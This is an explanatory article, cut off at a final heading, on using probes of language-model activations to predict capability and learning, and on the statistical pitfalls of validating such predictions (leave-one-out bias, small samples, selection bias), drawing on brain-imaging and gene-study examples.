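# Predicting what a language model can do or learn from its internal activations, and how to validate such predictions

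## What does it mean to predict a model's capability from its activations?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Researchers usually test what a model can do by asking it hundreds or thousands of questions and counting the correct answers. They can also record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on its way to an answer, and fit a small statistical model, called a probe, to predict the test results from them. Before the model has written a word, some probes predict whether it will get a particular question right. Others predict a model's overall score, or what it will learn from training it has not yet had.

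Researchers can collect millions of activations, but they often have few outcomes for a probe to predict. Much of what can go wrong with these predictions follows from this mismatch.

### Activations and probes

Most current language models are transformers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gives each token a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to every token's vector and adds it on:

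$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is a token's vector after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is the layer's update, which depends on the token's own vector and, through a mechanism called attention, on the vectors of earlier tokens. The running total is called the residual stream. Later work usually credits *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) with this picture of a transformer, in which every part adds to one shared vector rather than replacing it.

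Each activation vector is therefore identified by a layer and a token position, and there are many such vectors. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists 18 open models with 24 to 80 layers and residual streams of 2,880 to 8,192 dimensions. gpt-oss-20b is at the small end, with 24 layers and 2,880 dimensions according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). For a 100-token question, its residual stream contains 24 × 100 × 2,880 numbers, or about 6.9 million.

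Most probes use only a small part of a model's activations. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses one vector per question, taken from one layer at one of the last few tokens before the model starts its answer. By then the model has processed the whole question but has not generated any of the answer.

A linear probe is a list of weights $w$, one for each dimension of the activation vector, and its prediction is the weighted sum $\hat{y} = w \cdot h$ (often plus a constant). Fitting the probe means choosing $w$ while the language model itself stays frozen. If the label $y$ is a number, such as the share of attempts that succeed, the standard choice is ridge regression, which minimises

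$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w \cdot h_i)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

over the $n$ samples. If the label is 1 for success and 0 for failure, logistic regression first turns the weighted sum into a probability, $p_i = 1/(1 + e^{-w \cdot h_i})$, and then minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\right] + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The last term in both penalizes large weights, and the researcher has to choose its strength $\alpha$. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried eight values between 0.001 and 10,000.

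### Three targets, three sample sizes

*Item-level prediction* concerns one model and one question. Lugoloobi and colleagues give a model a mathematics problem, read the activation vector, and predict whether the most common of five sampled answers will be correct. Each question has its own outcome, so the sample size is the number of questions. They used one probe for each of five models (or settings of a model) to send every question to the option with the best trade-off between predicted success and price. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this matched the accuracy of the strongest option at roughly 70 per cent lower cost.

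*Model-level prediction* means predicting a whole model's score. Suppose a researcher runs the same 1,000 prompts through 20 models of equal width, averages each model's activation vectors, and regresses benchmark scores on the averages. Although she has recorded 20,000 vectors, she has only 20 samples, because each model has one benchmark score.

Developers often use these predictions to save time during training, when they want to check the performance of each checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe cut the time needed to evaluate a checkpoint of OLMo3-7B, an open model, from about an hour to about three minutes. If a checkpoint lags on some task, developers can then change the mixture of training data before training ends. The probe needs labels from ordinary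 evaluation, so it saves time only after the first round. It predicts success question by question, so fitting it uses thousands of questions, and averaging its predictions gives an estimate of the checkpoint's score. The number of checkpoints limits the evidence that this estimate rises and falls with the true score from one checkpoint to the next, however many questions each one is tested on.

*Learning prediction* means predicting what further training will change. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on geometric statements about 5,175 cities. The models differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model, or trained it further, to give the angle between two lines that each join two cities. In each fine-tuning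 example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world, while the test questions mixed the two groups. Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Before fine-tuning, all 278 models were at chance on the task, so their answers could not be used to predict which would do well.

Yang and Park ran 2,500 of the new questions through each frozen model and fitted a ridge probe to recover the correct angle from the activations. They scored each model by how well its probe did this. Across the models, this score had a correlation of 0.32 with the model's accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning.

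That correlation rests on 278 samples, one per model, although 278 × 2,500 = 695,000 activation vectors went into it. By the usual approximation (Fisher's), a correlation of 0.32 among 278 independent models has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.21 to 0.42. Counting each prompt as a sample would give an interval of 0.318 to 0.322, which is far too narrow. With 20 models the interval would run from −0.14 to 0.67, and the same correlation would hardly be evidence of anything. Recording more activations per model can make each model's own number less noisy, but it doesn't increase the sample size. Even the number of models overstates the number of independent samples when some models are closely related, such as successive checkpoints of one run.

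Predicting what a model can learn matters for safety because anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so its current behaviour understates what it could learn to do. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it as an attacker might, to test whether it would reach the company's "High" capability threshold in biology and chemistry or in cyber operations, and concluded that it did not. Developers could use a reliable forecast from activations to decide which models most need this expensive test, and to help choose which of several finished training runs to build on.

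### Overfitting and held-out data

Suppose two models have two activations each, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and benchmark scores of 40 and 70 per cent. A linear probe with weights (40, 70) reproduces both scores exactly. If the scores were swapped, weights (70, 40) would also fit them exactly. For a third model with activations (1, 1), either probe predicts an impossible score of 110 per cent. This is overfitting, because the probe fits the scores it was trained on but has learned nothing that carries over to other models.

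The same thing happens whenever there are at least as many dimensions as samples, unless some samples' vectors are linear combinations of others. E2H-AMC, one of the datasets that Lugoloobi and colleagues use, has 640 training questions. A vector from gpt-oss-20b has 2,880 dimensions, so an unpenalised linear probe has 2,880 weights with which to fit 640 labels. It could fit those labels perfectly even if they were assigned by coin flips.

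The penalty $\alpha$ reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. In the example of two models, $\alpha = 1$ halves the weights to (20, 35), and the prediction for the third model drops to 55, which looks sensible but would be the same if the two scores were swapped.

So a probe's fit to its own training data is close to worthless as evidence, and researchers divide their samples into three sets. They fit the probe's weights on the *training set* and use the *validation set* to choose among probes, for instance between layers, token positions and values of $\alpha$. The chosen probe's validation score tends to be too high, because it is the best of many. The *test set* should be used only once, at the end, and not for fitting or choosing probes. For E2H-AMC, the training, validation and test sets contain 640, 160 and 2,975 questions, respectively.

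With only 20 models, researchers have too few to set some aside as a separate test set, so they use cross-validation. In *k-fold* cross-validation, they divide the samples into $k$ parts, fit the probe on all parts but one, predict the part left out, and repeat until they have left out each part once. Five-fold cross-validation on 20 models fits five probes, each on 16 models, and scores each probe on the other 4. *Leave-one-out* cross-validation is the extreme case $k = n$, which here requires 20 probes, each fitted on 19 models and scored on the remaining one. The probe that predicts a sample is always fitted without it, but if the sample influenced the choice of layer or of $\alpha$, it was not fully held out.

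### How to score the predictions

The *correlation* between outcomes $y_i$ and predictions $\hat{y}_i$ is

$$r = \frac{\sum (y_i - \bar{y})(\hat{y}_i - m)}{\sqrt{\sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2 \, \sum (\hat{y}_i - m)^2}}$$

where $\bar{y}$ and $m$ are the two averages. It runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's version applies the same formula to ranks, so that only the order counts.

*Out-of-sample R²* compares the probe's squared error on held-out data with the error of someone who ignores the activations and always guesses the same value $c$, typically the average of the training labels:

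$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum (y_i - c)^2}$$

An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the constant guess, and there is no lower limit. Suppose three held-out models score 40, 50 and 60, the probe predicts 50, 60 and 70, and the constant guess is 50. The correlation is 1, but the probe's squared errors sum to 300 and those of the constant guess to 200, so R² is 1 − 300/200 = −0.5. Shifting or stretching all the predictions can lower R² without changing the correlation. Strongly negative values occur in practice. When Yang and Park fitted a linear map from activations to city coordinates on one group of cities and tested it on the other, some models had an R² below −10, which means a squared error more than eleven times that of a constant guess.

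For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual score is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of success–failure pairs in which the probe gives the success the higher value, with ties counting half. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 and 0.4 to two questions the model solved, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two it failed. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. Like Spearman's correlation, AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so a probe that gives every success 0.02 and every failure 0.01 scores a perfect 1 even though its probabilities are badly off.

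An AUROC can depend on just a few problems. For gpt-oss-20b at its highest reasoning setting, Lugoloobi and colleagues report that a probe's AUROC was 0.761 on validation problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but 0.286, well below chance, on 30 test problems. The lower score matches 16 correctly ordered pairs out of 56. A 30-problem test has 56 pairs of one solved and one failed problem when the model fails exactly two problems, as this one did on AIME 2025. If the score comes from those two failures, each determines half of it, and any score on this test, high or low, would be weak evidence about whether the probe works on AIME.

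### Decoding, predicting, using

People often confuse three claims about a successful probe. The weakest is that some piece of information can be *decoded* from the activations. A stronger claim is that this information *predicts performance* on new cases. A separate claim is that the model *uses* it.

A problem's difficulty for people can differ from its difficulty for a model. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared the two on E2H-AMC, using a rating calculated from human students' results and the model's own success rate. A linear probe on the activations of gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning recovered the human rating with a Spearman correlation of 0.83, but the model's success rate with only 0.40. The model solves many problems that students find hard, so a researcher who used the human difficulty found in its activations to forecast its failures would be using the wrong measure.

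A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give a simple example in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. One half of a layer's activations contains the information, and all later layers depend only on the other half. A probe will find the information, but that information has no effect on the network's output. They think this could easily happen in practice, since a linear map from a high-dimensional space is powerful enough to pick out some simple fact about the world that the network ignores.

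To test whether a network uses the information in its activations, you have to change those activations and see how its output changes. For example, in 2017 Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever found a neuron in a network trained on Amazon reviews whose activation tracked whether a review was positive. Holding the neuron at a fixed value made the network write positive or negative text, depending on the value.

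Someone who only wants an efficient evaluation doesn't need to claim that the model uses the information the probe detects. A probe that detects a by-product of success is good enough as long as the two remain correlated, though there is less reason to trust it once the model or the questions change.

Evidence that a model uses a representation also does not guarantee that measurements of that representation will predict capability well. Yang and Park trained the internal activations of two of their poor models to match those of a good model, and accuracy after fine-tuning rose from below 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.27. Training the poor models to imitate the good model's outputs left them at 0.07. This is strong evidence that the representation matters, but simple geometric summaries of it, such as its effective number of dimensions, correlated with the outcome at 0.16 or less. Even the angle probe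 was unreliable, since the tenth of the models that it ranked highest contained only 7 of the 15 best.

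## How far can a leave-one-out score on a small sample be trusted?

If the researcher fixes the whole pipeline (layer, token position, penalty) before looking at any results, leave-one-out cross-validation slightly overestimates the final probe's error on average. Each probe trains on every sample but one and is tested on the sample left out, so it has one sample fewer to learn from than the final probe. Although people expect the score to be nearly as inflated as a training score, no probe is tested on a sample it trained on.

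This bias can be small, as it is for a predictor that ignores the activations and always guesses the average score of its training models. If the models are independent and their scores have variance $\sigma^2$, the predictor's expected squared error on a new model is $\sigma^2(1 + 1/n)$ when it averages $n$ models. Leave-one-out averages only $n-1$ models, so it estimates $\sigma^2(1 + 1/(n-1))$. With 20 models, that estimate is 0.25 per cent too high on average. Five-fold cross-validation trains on 16 of the 20, and its estimate is 1.2 per cent too high. The bias can be larger for a probe with thousands of weights, but Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, point out that using more folds reduces it, and leave-one-out uses the most folds possible.

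Low bias only means that the estimate would be about right on average over many repeats of the study. A single study of 20 models can be far off in either direction, and people tend to publish the studies that come out high. The low bias also applies only to the average error. A correlation or an AUROC computed from the same predictions can be badly biased, usually downwards.

### A shortcut for linear regression

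For linear regression, one fit is enough to get all the leave-one-out errors. Let $\hat{y}_i$ be the prediction for sample $i$ from the probe fitted on all the samples, and $p_i$ the prediction from the probe fitted without sample $i$. The *leverage* $h_i$ is how far $\hat{y}_i$ moves when $y_i$ goes up by one and everything else stays the same. Then

$$y_i - p_i = \frac{y_i - \hat{y}_i}{1 - h_i}$$

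To see why, suppose we fit the probe without sample $i$, then add a made-up sample with the same activations as sample $i$ and a score of $p_i$. The probe already predicts this score perfectly, so refitting changes nothing. If we then change the made-up score from $p_i$ to the real value $y_i$ and refit, the prediction moves by $h_i(y_i - p_i)$. This gives $\hat{y}_i = p_i + h_i(y_i - p_i)$, which rearranges to the formula. The argument also works for ridge regression with a fixed $\alpha$.

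In an example with four models and one activation each, the fitted line is $\hat{y} = 35 + 8x$. For a line, the leverage of model $i$ is $h_i = 1/n + (x_i - \bar{x})^2 / \sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2$.

| Activation | Score | Prediction, full fit | Residual | Leverage | Leave-one-out error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 43 | −3 | 0.7 | −10 |
| 2 | 60 | 51 | 9 | 0.3 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 50 | 59 | −9 | 0.3 | −12.9 |
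| 4 | 70 | 67 | 3 | 0.7 | 10 |

The line has an R² of 0.64 on its training data, but its leave-one-out R² is −0.06, because the squared leave-one-out errors sum to 531, compared with 500 for always guessing the overall average of 55. The first model's residual was small mainly because the fit included that model. A line fitted to the other three predicts a score of 50 for it, but it scored 40.

Leverage lies between 0 and 1, so a leave-one-out error is never smaller than the corresponding residual. The leverages add up to the number of fitted weights, which is two here (a slope and a constant). An unpenalised probe with more dimensions than samples typically has a leverage of 1 and a residual of 0 for every sample, so the formula becomes 0/0. The shortcut therefore needs a penalty for most probes on activations.

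### Why a useless probe can have a squared correlation of 1

Consider again the predictor that always gives the average of its training scores. When sample $i$ is left out, it predicts

$$\hat{y}_i = \frac{n\bar{y} - y_i}{n-1} = \bar{y} - \frac{y_i - \bar{y}}{n-1}$$

The higher the score left out, the lower the average of the rest. Suppose eight models score 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80, and each model's score is predicted as the average of the other seven. The prediction is then 40 for the best model and 50 for the worst. The predictions decrease linearly as the true scores rise, so their correlation with the true scores is exactly −1. This holds for any number of models and any scores, unless all the scores are equal.

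The prediction error is $y_i - \hat{y}_i = \frac{n}{n-1}(y_i - \bar{y})$. Measured against the overall average, the predictor therefore has

$$R^2 = 1 - \left(\frac{n}{n-1}\right)^2$$

At $n = 8$ this is $1 - (8/7)^2 = -0.31$, which correctly shows that the predictor is worse than a constant. The squared correlation is 1.0, which would normally mean a perfect fit.

*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) calls this effect distributional bias. *Stacked Penalized Logistic Regression for Selecting Views in Multi-View Learning* (Van Loon, Fokkema and colleagues, 2020) had already proved that the correlation is −1 and that it weakens with fewer folds.

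A ridge probe with a strong penalty nearly ignores the activations. If the activations contain little information about the scores, its predictions stay close to the training average and the same negative correlation appears. Austin and colleagues tested this on random features and random yes-or-no labels, where a fair evaluation gives an AUROC of 0.5. Under leave-one-out, logistic regression averaged 0.23, and with the strongest penalties it scored 0. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, whose predictions stay less close to the average, both scored 0.48. So a leave-one-out AUROC well below 0.5 is not evidence that a probe has found a real but reversed relationship.

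The bias can also mislead a researcher who combines several probes. Van Loon and colleagues consider a second regression that takes the leave-one-out predictions of two first-stage models as its inputs. One model found no signal and always predicts the training average, while the other has a real but imperfect signal. The second regression gives the useless model a weight of $1 - n$ and the good one a weight of 0, because the held-out scores can be calculated exactly from the useless model's predictions. Someone who combined probes from two layers this way could discard the informative layer. Forbidding negative weights prevents this.

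### Which summaries to report

The safest summaries measure prediction error directly, such as the average absolute error in benchmark points. Out-of-sample R² is also fine if the researcher pools the errors from all folds and states the constant guess used as the baseline. The fairest baseline is the average of each fold's training scores, because the probe learned from those same scores. With this baseline, always predicting the training average gives an R² of exactly 0. The choice of baseline makes a big difference on tiny samples. In the four-model example, switching from the overall average to the training averages raises R² from −0.06 to 0.40.

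Averaging a separate R² for each fold is a mistake. It's impossible with leave-one-out, since a single held-out score has no variance to explain, and the result can be misleading with slightly larger folds. Simmons (2026), in *Figuring Out Figure 1*, reanalysed a figure about 15 small psychology experiments in which the averaged R² fell as low as −0.88. That experiment had 113 participants, and one fold of 11 people had an R² of −8.1. Nearly all of the 11 had given the top rating, and the baseline was the average of those same 11 ratings, which can't be calculated without the held-out data. When he pooled the predictions across folds, the lowest R² among the 15 experiments was −0.15.

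A study can report the correlation, with its sign, next to the errors, but it should never report a squared correlation as R². Squaring removes the sign, so a reader who sees only "R² = 0.8" can't tell whether the predictions were good or systematically backwards. Simmons notes that caret, a popular package for the R programming language, uses the squared correlation within each fold, so its cross-validated R² is never negative.

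### Rebalancing the training set

Austin and colleagues remove the bias in a yes-or-no task by also dropping a randomly chosen training sample with the opposite label to the one being tested. For example, if the model solved four of eight questions, holding out a solved question leaves three solved among the other seven, and dropping an unsolved one makes it three of six. Holding out an unsolved question leaves four solved among seven, and dropping a solved one also makes it three of six. The training average is therefore the same in every fold and carries no information about the held-out label.

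On random data, this correction brought logistic regression back to an AUROC of about 0.5. On 49 public datasets, each cut down to 50 samples, it raised the median AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81. The gains were much smaller in reruns of four published biomedical analyses, such as 0.817 to 0.833 in one and 0.692 to 0.697 in another. A classifier that separates the classes well has little tendency to predict the average, so there is less to correct.

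Ordinary leave-one-out also favours weak penalties, because a strong penalty pushes predictions towards the training average, where the bias lowers the score most. In the analysis whose score rose to 0.833, the best penalty under leave-one-out was at least 10,000 times weaker than the best one under rebalancing. This matters for probes with thousands of dimensions and few samples, because they need a strong penalty.

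Numerical scores are harder to rebalance, because usually no single removal restores the average exactly. The method instead drops the sample that brings the training average closest to the overall average without passing it. On random data this moved the median R² from −0.016 to −0.009, and on real regression datasets it made almost no difference (0.44 with and without it). For model-level probes, reporting errors instead of correlations is therefore more useful than rebalancing.

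Austin and colleagues advise against the alternative of keeping all the samples and rescaling each prediction by the average and spread of that probe's predictions on its training set. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training sample can only output 0 or 1, and rescaling splits these ties in a way that leaks the held-out label. On random data with very unequal classes, its AUROC rose above 0.8 with rescaling.

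### How wide is the uncertainty?

Suppose the predictions for eight independent models have a correlation of 0.9 with their true scores. Fisher's approximation transforms the correlation to $z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = 1.47$, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3} = 0.45$. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and transforming back gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.53 to 0.98, so the predictions and true scores could share anywhere from 28 to 96 per cent of their variance. With 20 models, the interval for the correlation is 0.76 to 0.96.

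Even these intervals are probably too narrow for leave-one-out, because the formula assumes that the pairs of predictions and scores are independent. Any two of the eight probes share six of their seven training models. An unusual model affects the predictions for all seven others because it is in the training set for each of them.

The same problem affects the most common error bar, which is the standard deviation of the individual errors divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Let $a_1$ be the variance of one squared error and $a_3$ the covariance between the squared errors of two different samples. Under leave-one-out, the variance of the average error is

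$$\frac{a_1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,a_3$$

The usual error bar is calculated from the first term alone. With 20 samples and a correlation of 0.05 between errors, the second term is $0.95 \times 0.05\,a_1 = 0.0475\,a_1$, nearly as large as the first, $0.05\,a_1$. The true variance is then almost twice what the usual formula gives.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator based on the errors of a single run can give an unbiased estimate of the cross-validation score's variance for all distributions of data. Intuitively, if shared training data pushes all the errors up together, their spread stays the same, so within that run the shift looks just like a higher true error.

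Bates and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation that resembles a probing study, with 90 samples and 1,000 features, of which only four mattered. They ran ten-fold cross-validation and computed the usual 90 per cent intervals. These should have missed the true error 10 per cent of the time but missed it 31 per cent of the time. The usual formula underestimated the variance by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. Their remedy repeats cross-validation inside many subsamples to measure how far off it tends to be, and the resulting intervals had roughly the right coverage in many of their tests. (They call this nested cross-validation, a name that more often refers to choosing a probe's settings in an inner loop.)

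They also prove that in ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, once the features are given, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the true error of the particular model fitted to the data. It estimates the average error that the same procedure would have on other training sets of the same size. So a good leave-one-out score from 20 language models is evidence about the procedure for building the probe. Fresh test data is needed to tell whether those 20 models produced a better or worse probe than usual.

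### Evidence from brain imaging

Like researchers who probe language models, those who predict diagnoses or behaviour from brain scans have far more measurements than examples, with tens of thousands of measurements per person and often fewer than 100 people. Some brain-imaging datasets are now large enough that researchers can draw small samples from them and check how accurate the small-sample results are.

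In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) simulated a classifier with a true accuracy of 75 per cent and compared its cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new samples. From this simulation and real brain data, he estimated error bars (5th to 95th percentile) of about ±15 percentage points with 30 samples, ±10 with 100, ±6 with 300 and ±3 with 1,000. Leave-one-out was only slightly worse than repeatedly holding out a random fifth of the data. Error bars based on the spread across folds were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. *Validating the Validation* (2019) adapted his simulation to AUROC and found the same kind of overconfidence.

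Most of this error comes from having too few test cases. Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, used brain scans from 1,868 people, half of them with depression. A classifier trained and tested on the full dataset was 61 per cent accurate. They drew 1,000 random samples of 20 people and ran leave-one-out on each. The accuracies ranged from 10 to 95 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Twenty independent yes-or-no outcomes would give a standard deviation of only about 11 points. With samples of 100 people, the standard deviation of the leave-one-out accuracies fell to 6 points.

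Leave-one-out uses the same people for training and testing, so Flint and colleagues varied the two separately. When they trained on 20 people and tested on 300, accuracy never went above 69 per cent. When they trained on 1,254 people and tested on 20, accuracy ranged from 35 to 95 per cent and was at least 70 per cent in 30 per cent of the tests. A mediocre classifier can therefore look excellent because the test set is small, although a small training set can still produce a bad classifier.

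These errors go both ways, so they would cancel out if every result were published. In practice, a team that gets 85 per cent is more likely to publish than one that gets 45 per cent, which will probably try something else. If journals accepted only accuracies of 70 per cent or more, every published result on this task would overstate the true accuracy. Something like this seems to have happened in the literature. Flint and colleagues report that earlier small studies of depression had accuracies of 80 per cent or more. They also report that 49 teams in an open competition, using the larger dataset from which Flint's sample was drawn, got only 60 to 65 per cent on a large independent test set. Varoquaux found that reported accuracy often falls as samples grow, across several reviews of brain-imaging studies. Larger samples are also more varied, which could explain part of the decline, but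 this seems unlikely to explain all of a gap as large as the one in the depression studies.

Cross-validation is still much better than scoring a model on the same data used to fit it. In *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies*, Goltermann, Winter and colleagues (2026) used 3,401 scans to look for links between body mass index and grey matter density at different points in the brain. At one point, the full data showed no link. Yet in random samples of 25 people, body mass index appeared to explain up to 43 per cent of the variance at that point (R² = 0.429) when they fitted and scored the model on the same people. With five-fold cross-validation, the average R² at that point was below zero at every sample size.

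The strongest real link had an R² of 0.036, and cross-validation needed about 100 people to reliably give a positive value. In smaller samples, the cross-validated R² was mostly negative whether or not there was a real link. A negative score from 25 samples is therefore weak evidence that no link exists. Goltermann and colleagues also found a few small samples in which the effect was still hugely inflated after cross-validation. Such results are rare, but they are the most likely to be published.

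Wang, McPherson and colleagues (2026), in *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile*, studied a more flexible method on data from 40,514 people. The method finds the weighted sum of 162 brain measures and the weighted sum of 43 behavioural measures that correlate most strongly with each other. When they fitted its 205 weights to 50 people, the correlation was 1.00 every time, but on new people it averaged −0.03. They also cross-validated the method by repeatedly fitting it to part of the 50 and scoring it on the rest. The cross-validated correlation averaged 0.01, close to the result on new people, but its standard deviation was 0.24, so individual samples of 50 often gave sizeable positive or negative correlations. They needed about 500 people for replicable results.

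### What carries over to probes

The same algebra applies whether the numbers come from a brain or a transformer, and selective publication has the same effect. If some measurement of activations is unrelated to benchmark scores, its correlation with them across eight independent models will be 0.62 or higher one time in 20. If ten teams each try a different useless measurement, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them gets such a result. A reader who sees only that team's result can't tell that it arose by chance.

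The sample sizes from brain imaging do not carry over to language models. Thresholds like 100 or 500 people depend on how strong the link is between the measurements and the outcome, and on how noisy the measurements are. Brain scans are noisy and people differ in many irrelevant ways, whereas running the same prompt through the same model gives almost exactly the same activations each time. Varoquaux's error bars also apply to yes-or-no outcomes, such as a diagnosis, and a benchmark score contains more information than that.

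Item-level prediction can often avoid this problem, because new questions are much easier to collect than new patients. If a fixed probe classifies three quarters of the 2,975 E2H-AMC test questions correctly and the questions are independent, sampling error is only about ±1.3 percentage points (again from the 5th to the 95th percentile). A score from a 30-question competition has about as much sampling error as one from a 30-patient study.

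Model-level prediction is closer to the brain-imaging case, and is worse in one way, because language models are often closely related while the people in a brain study mostly are not. But language models also differ enormously in ability, and the true correlations may be much higher than those between brains and behaviour. A stronger correlation takes fewer samples to establish. Among people with a history of psychoactive substance use, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 on new people after training on 487, but they needed 1,116 healthy participants to reach the same level. Even so, a high correlation from eight models doesn't show that eight are enough, because a weak true correlation can also appear high by chance in a sample that small.

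## How does choosing the layer or the probe inflate a cross-validated score?

One team that tests ten useless measurements is as likely to find an impressive correlation by chance as ten teams that test one each. Cross-validation protects only against overfitting in the steps it repeats in each fold. A researcher who uses all the benchmark scores to choose a layer, and then cross-validates only the final fit, gets a score that is too high. Statisticians call this selection bias.

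Suppose a researcher has ten models and has averaged each model's activations at each layer into one number. Layer 17 correlates best with the ten benchmark scores, so she runs leave-one-out cross-validation on layer 17. In the first fold, she fits a line to models 2 to 10 and predicts model 1. The line's slope and constant don't depend on model 1's score, but the choice of layer 17 does. If layer 17 predicted model 1 badly, its correlation across all ten models would have been lower, and she would probably have chosen another layer. So she has already used model 1's score to filter out layers that predict it badly, and she has done the same with the other nine models' scores.

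### Ten models and 100 useless features

To see how large the effect can be, suppose the ten models are independent and the researcher measures 100 features of their activations. All the features are pure noise, unrelated to the scores and to each other. With ten samples and normally distributed values, the correlation $r$ between one such feature and the scores satisfies

$$P(|r| \le x) = \frac{35}{16}\left(x - x^3 + \frac{3x^5}{5} - \frac{x^7}{7}\right)$$

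At $x = 0.787$ this probability is 0.9931, so the probability that all 100 correlations are at or below 0.787 in size is $0.9931^{100} = 0.50$. The best of 100 useless features therefore has a median absolute correlation of 0.79.

She keeps this feature and runs leave-one-out. A line has two fitted weights, so the ten leverages add up to 2. If they are all equal, each is 0.2, and each leave-one-out error is the ordinary residual divided by 0.8. The squared residuals add up to $1 - 0.787^2 = 0.381$ of the total squared variation in the scores, so

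$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.381}{0.8^2} = 0.40$$

For normally distributed features, whose leverages are unequal, the same correlation gives 0.38 on average. Either number would look like a real result, but there was nothing to find. The inflation grows with the number of features she tries:

| Independent useless features | Median best absolute correlation | Leave-one-out R² (equal leverage) |
| --- | --- | --- |
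| 1 | 0.242 | −0.47 |
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.787 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.884 | 0.66 |

The remedy is to repeat the feature selection in every fold. She sets one model aside, computes all 100 correlations from the other nine, keeps the best feature, fits the line and predicts the model she set aside. The best of the 100 correlations is usually above 0.8, so the line is steep, but it doesn't help predict that model.

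If the scores have variance $\sigma^2$, predicting the average of nine models would give an expected squared error of $\sigma^2(1 + 1/9) = 1.11\sigma^2$. The false slope adds

$$0.673 \times 8\sigma^2 \times \frac{1}{6} \times \frac{10}{9} = 1.00\,\sigma^2$$

Here 0.673 is the average squared correlation of the best feature, and $8\sigma^2$ is the expected sum of squares of the nine scores. The 1/6 is the expected inverse of the feature's own sum of squares, and 10/9 is the expected squared distance of the new model's feature from the average of the nine. The total is $2.11\sigma^2$. Always guessing the average of all ten scores has an expected squared error of $0.9\sigma^2$, so R² is about $1 - 2.11/0.9 = -1.34$.

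So the score falls from 0.40 to −1.34 when the choice is made inside the folds. With each fold's training average as the baseline, it falls from 0.52 to −0.90. The negative score is correct, because a line chosen and fitted this way would predict new models worse than a constant would.

### The same mistake in gene studies

Cancer researchers ran into this problem in the early 2000s, when they began measuring thousands of genes in a few dozen tissue samples. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman give the standard example in *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009). They generate 50 samples in two equal classes, with 5,000 random predictors, and keep the 100 predictors that correlate most strongly with the class labels. They then cross-validate a nearest-neighbour classifier on those 100 and get an average error of 3 per cent, although the true error of any classifier on such data is 50 per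 cent.

The 100 predictors are the top 2 per cent of 5,000, so by chance each has a correlation of at least about 0.33 with the labels. Each would classify poorly alone, but together they separate the two classes almost perfectly. They also separate the samples that cross-validation later leaves out, because those samples' labels were used to pick the predictors.

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) showed in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* that published results had this flaw. One of their datasets has 2,000 gene measurements for each of 62 colon samples, 40 from tumours and 22 from normal tissue. They added genes one at a time, each time choosing the gene that most reduced the leave-one-out error on all 62 samples. With three genes, that error was 6.5 per cent. When they repeated the gene selection inside each fold of a ten-fold cross-validation,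 the error was about 15 per cent. The same change raised the error from zero to about 5 per cent on a leukaemia dataset with 72 samples. The two types of leukaemia are easier to tell apart, so selection could improve the apparent result less.

They then shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times, which removes any real link between genes and labels. They used a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, and repeatedly dropped the least useful genes. The leave-one-out error was close to zero with 128 genes left and only about 10 per cent with eight. When they selected the genes inside the folds, the estimated error was between 40 and 45 per cent, which is reasonable for random labels.

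A separate test set doesn't help if it was used in the selection. Ambroise and McLachlan discuss an earlier study that chose three genes using all the samples and only then split the samples at random into training and test sets. The study's test error on the leukaemia data, averaged over 200 splits, was zero. Choosing a layer using all the data and then holding out 20 per cent of it for testing is the same mistake.

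### Tuning is also a choice

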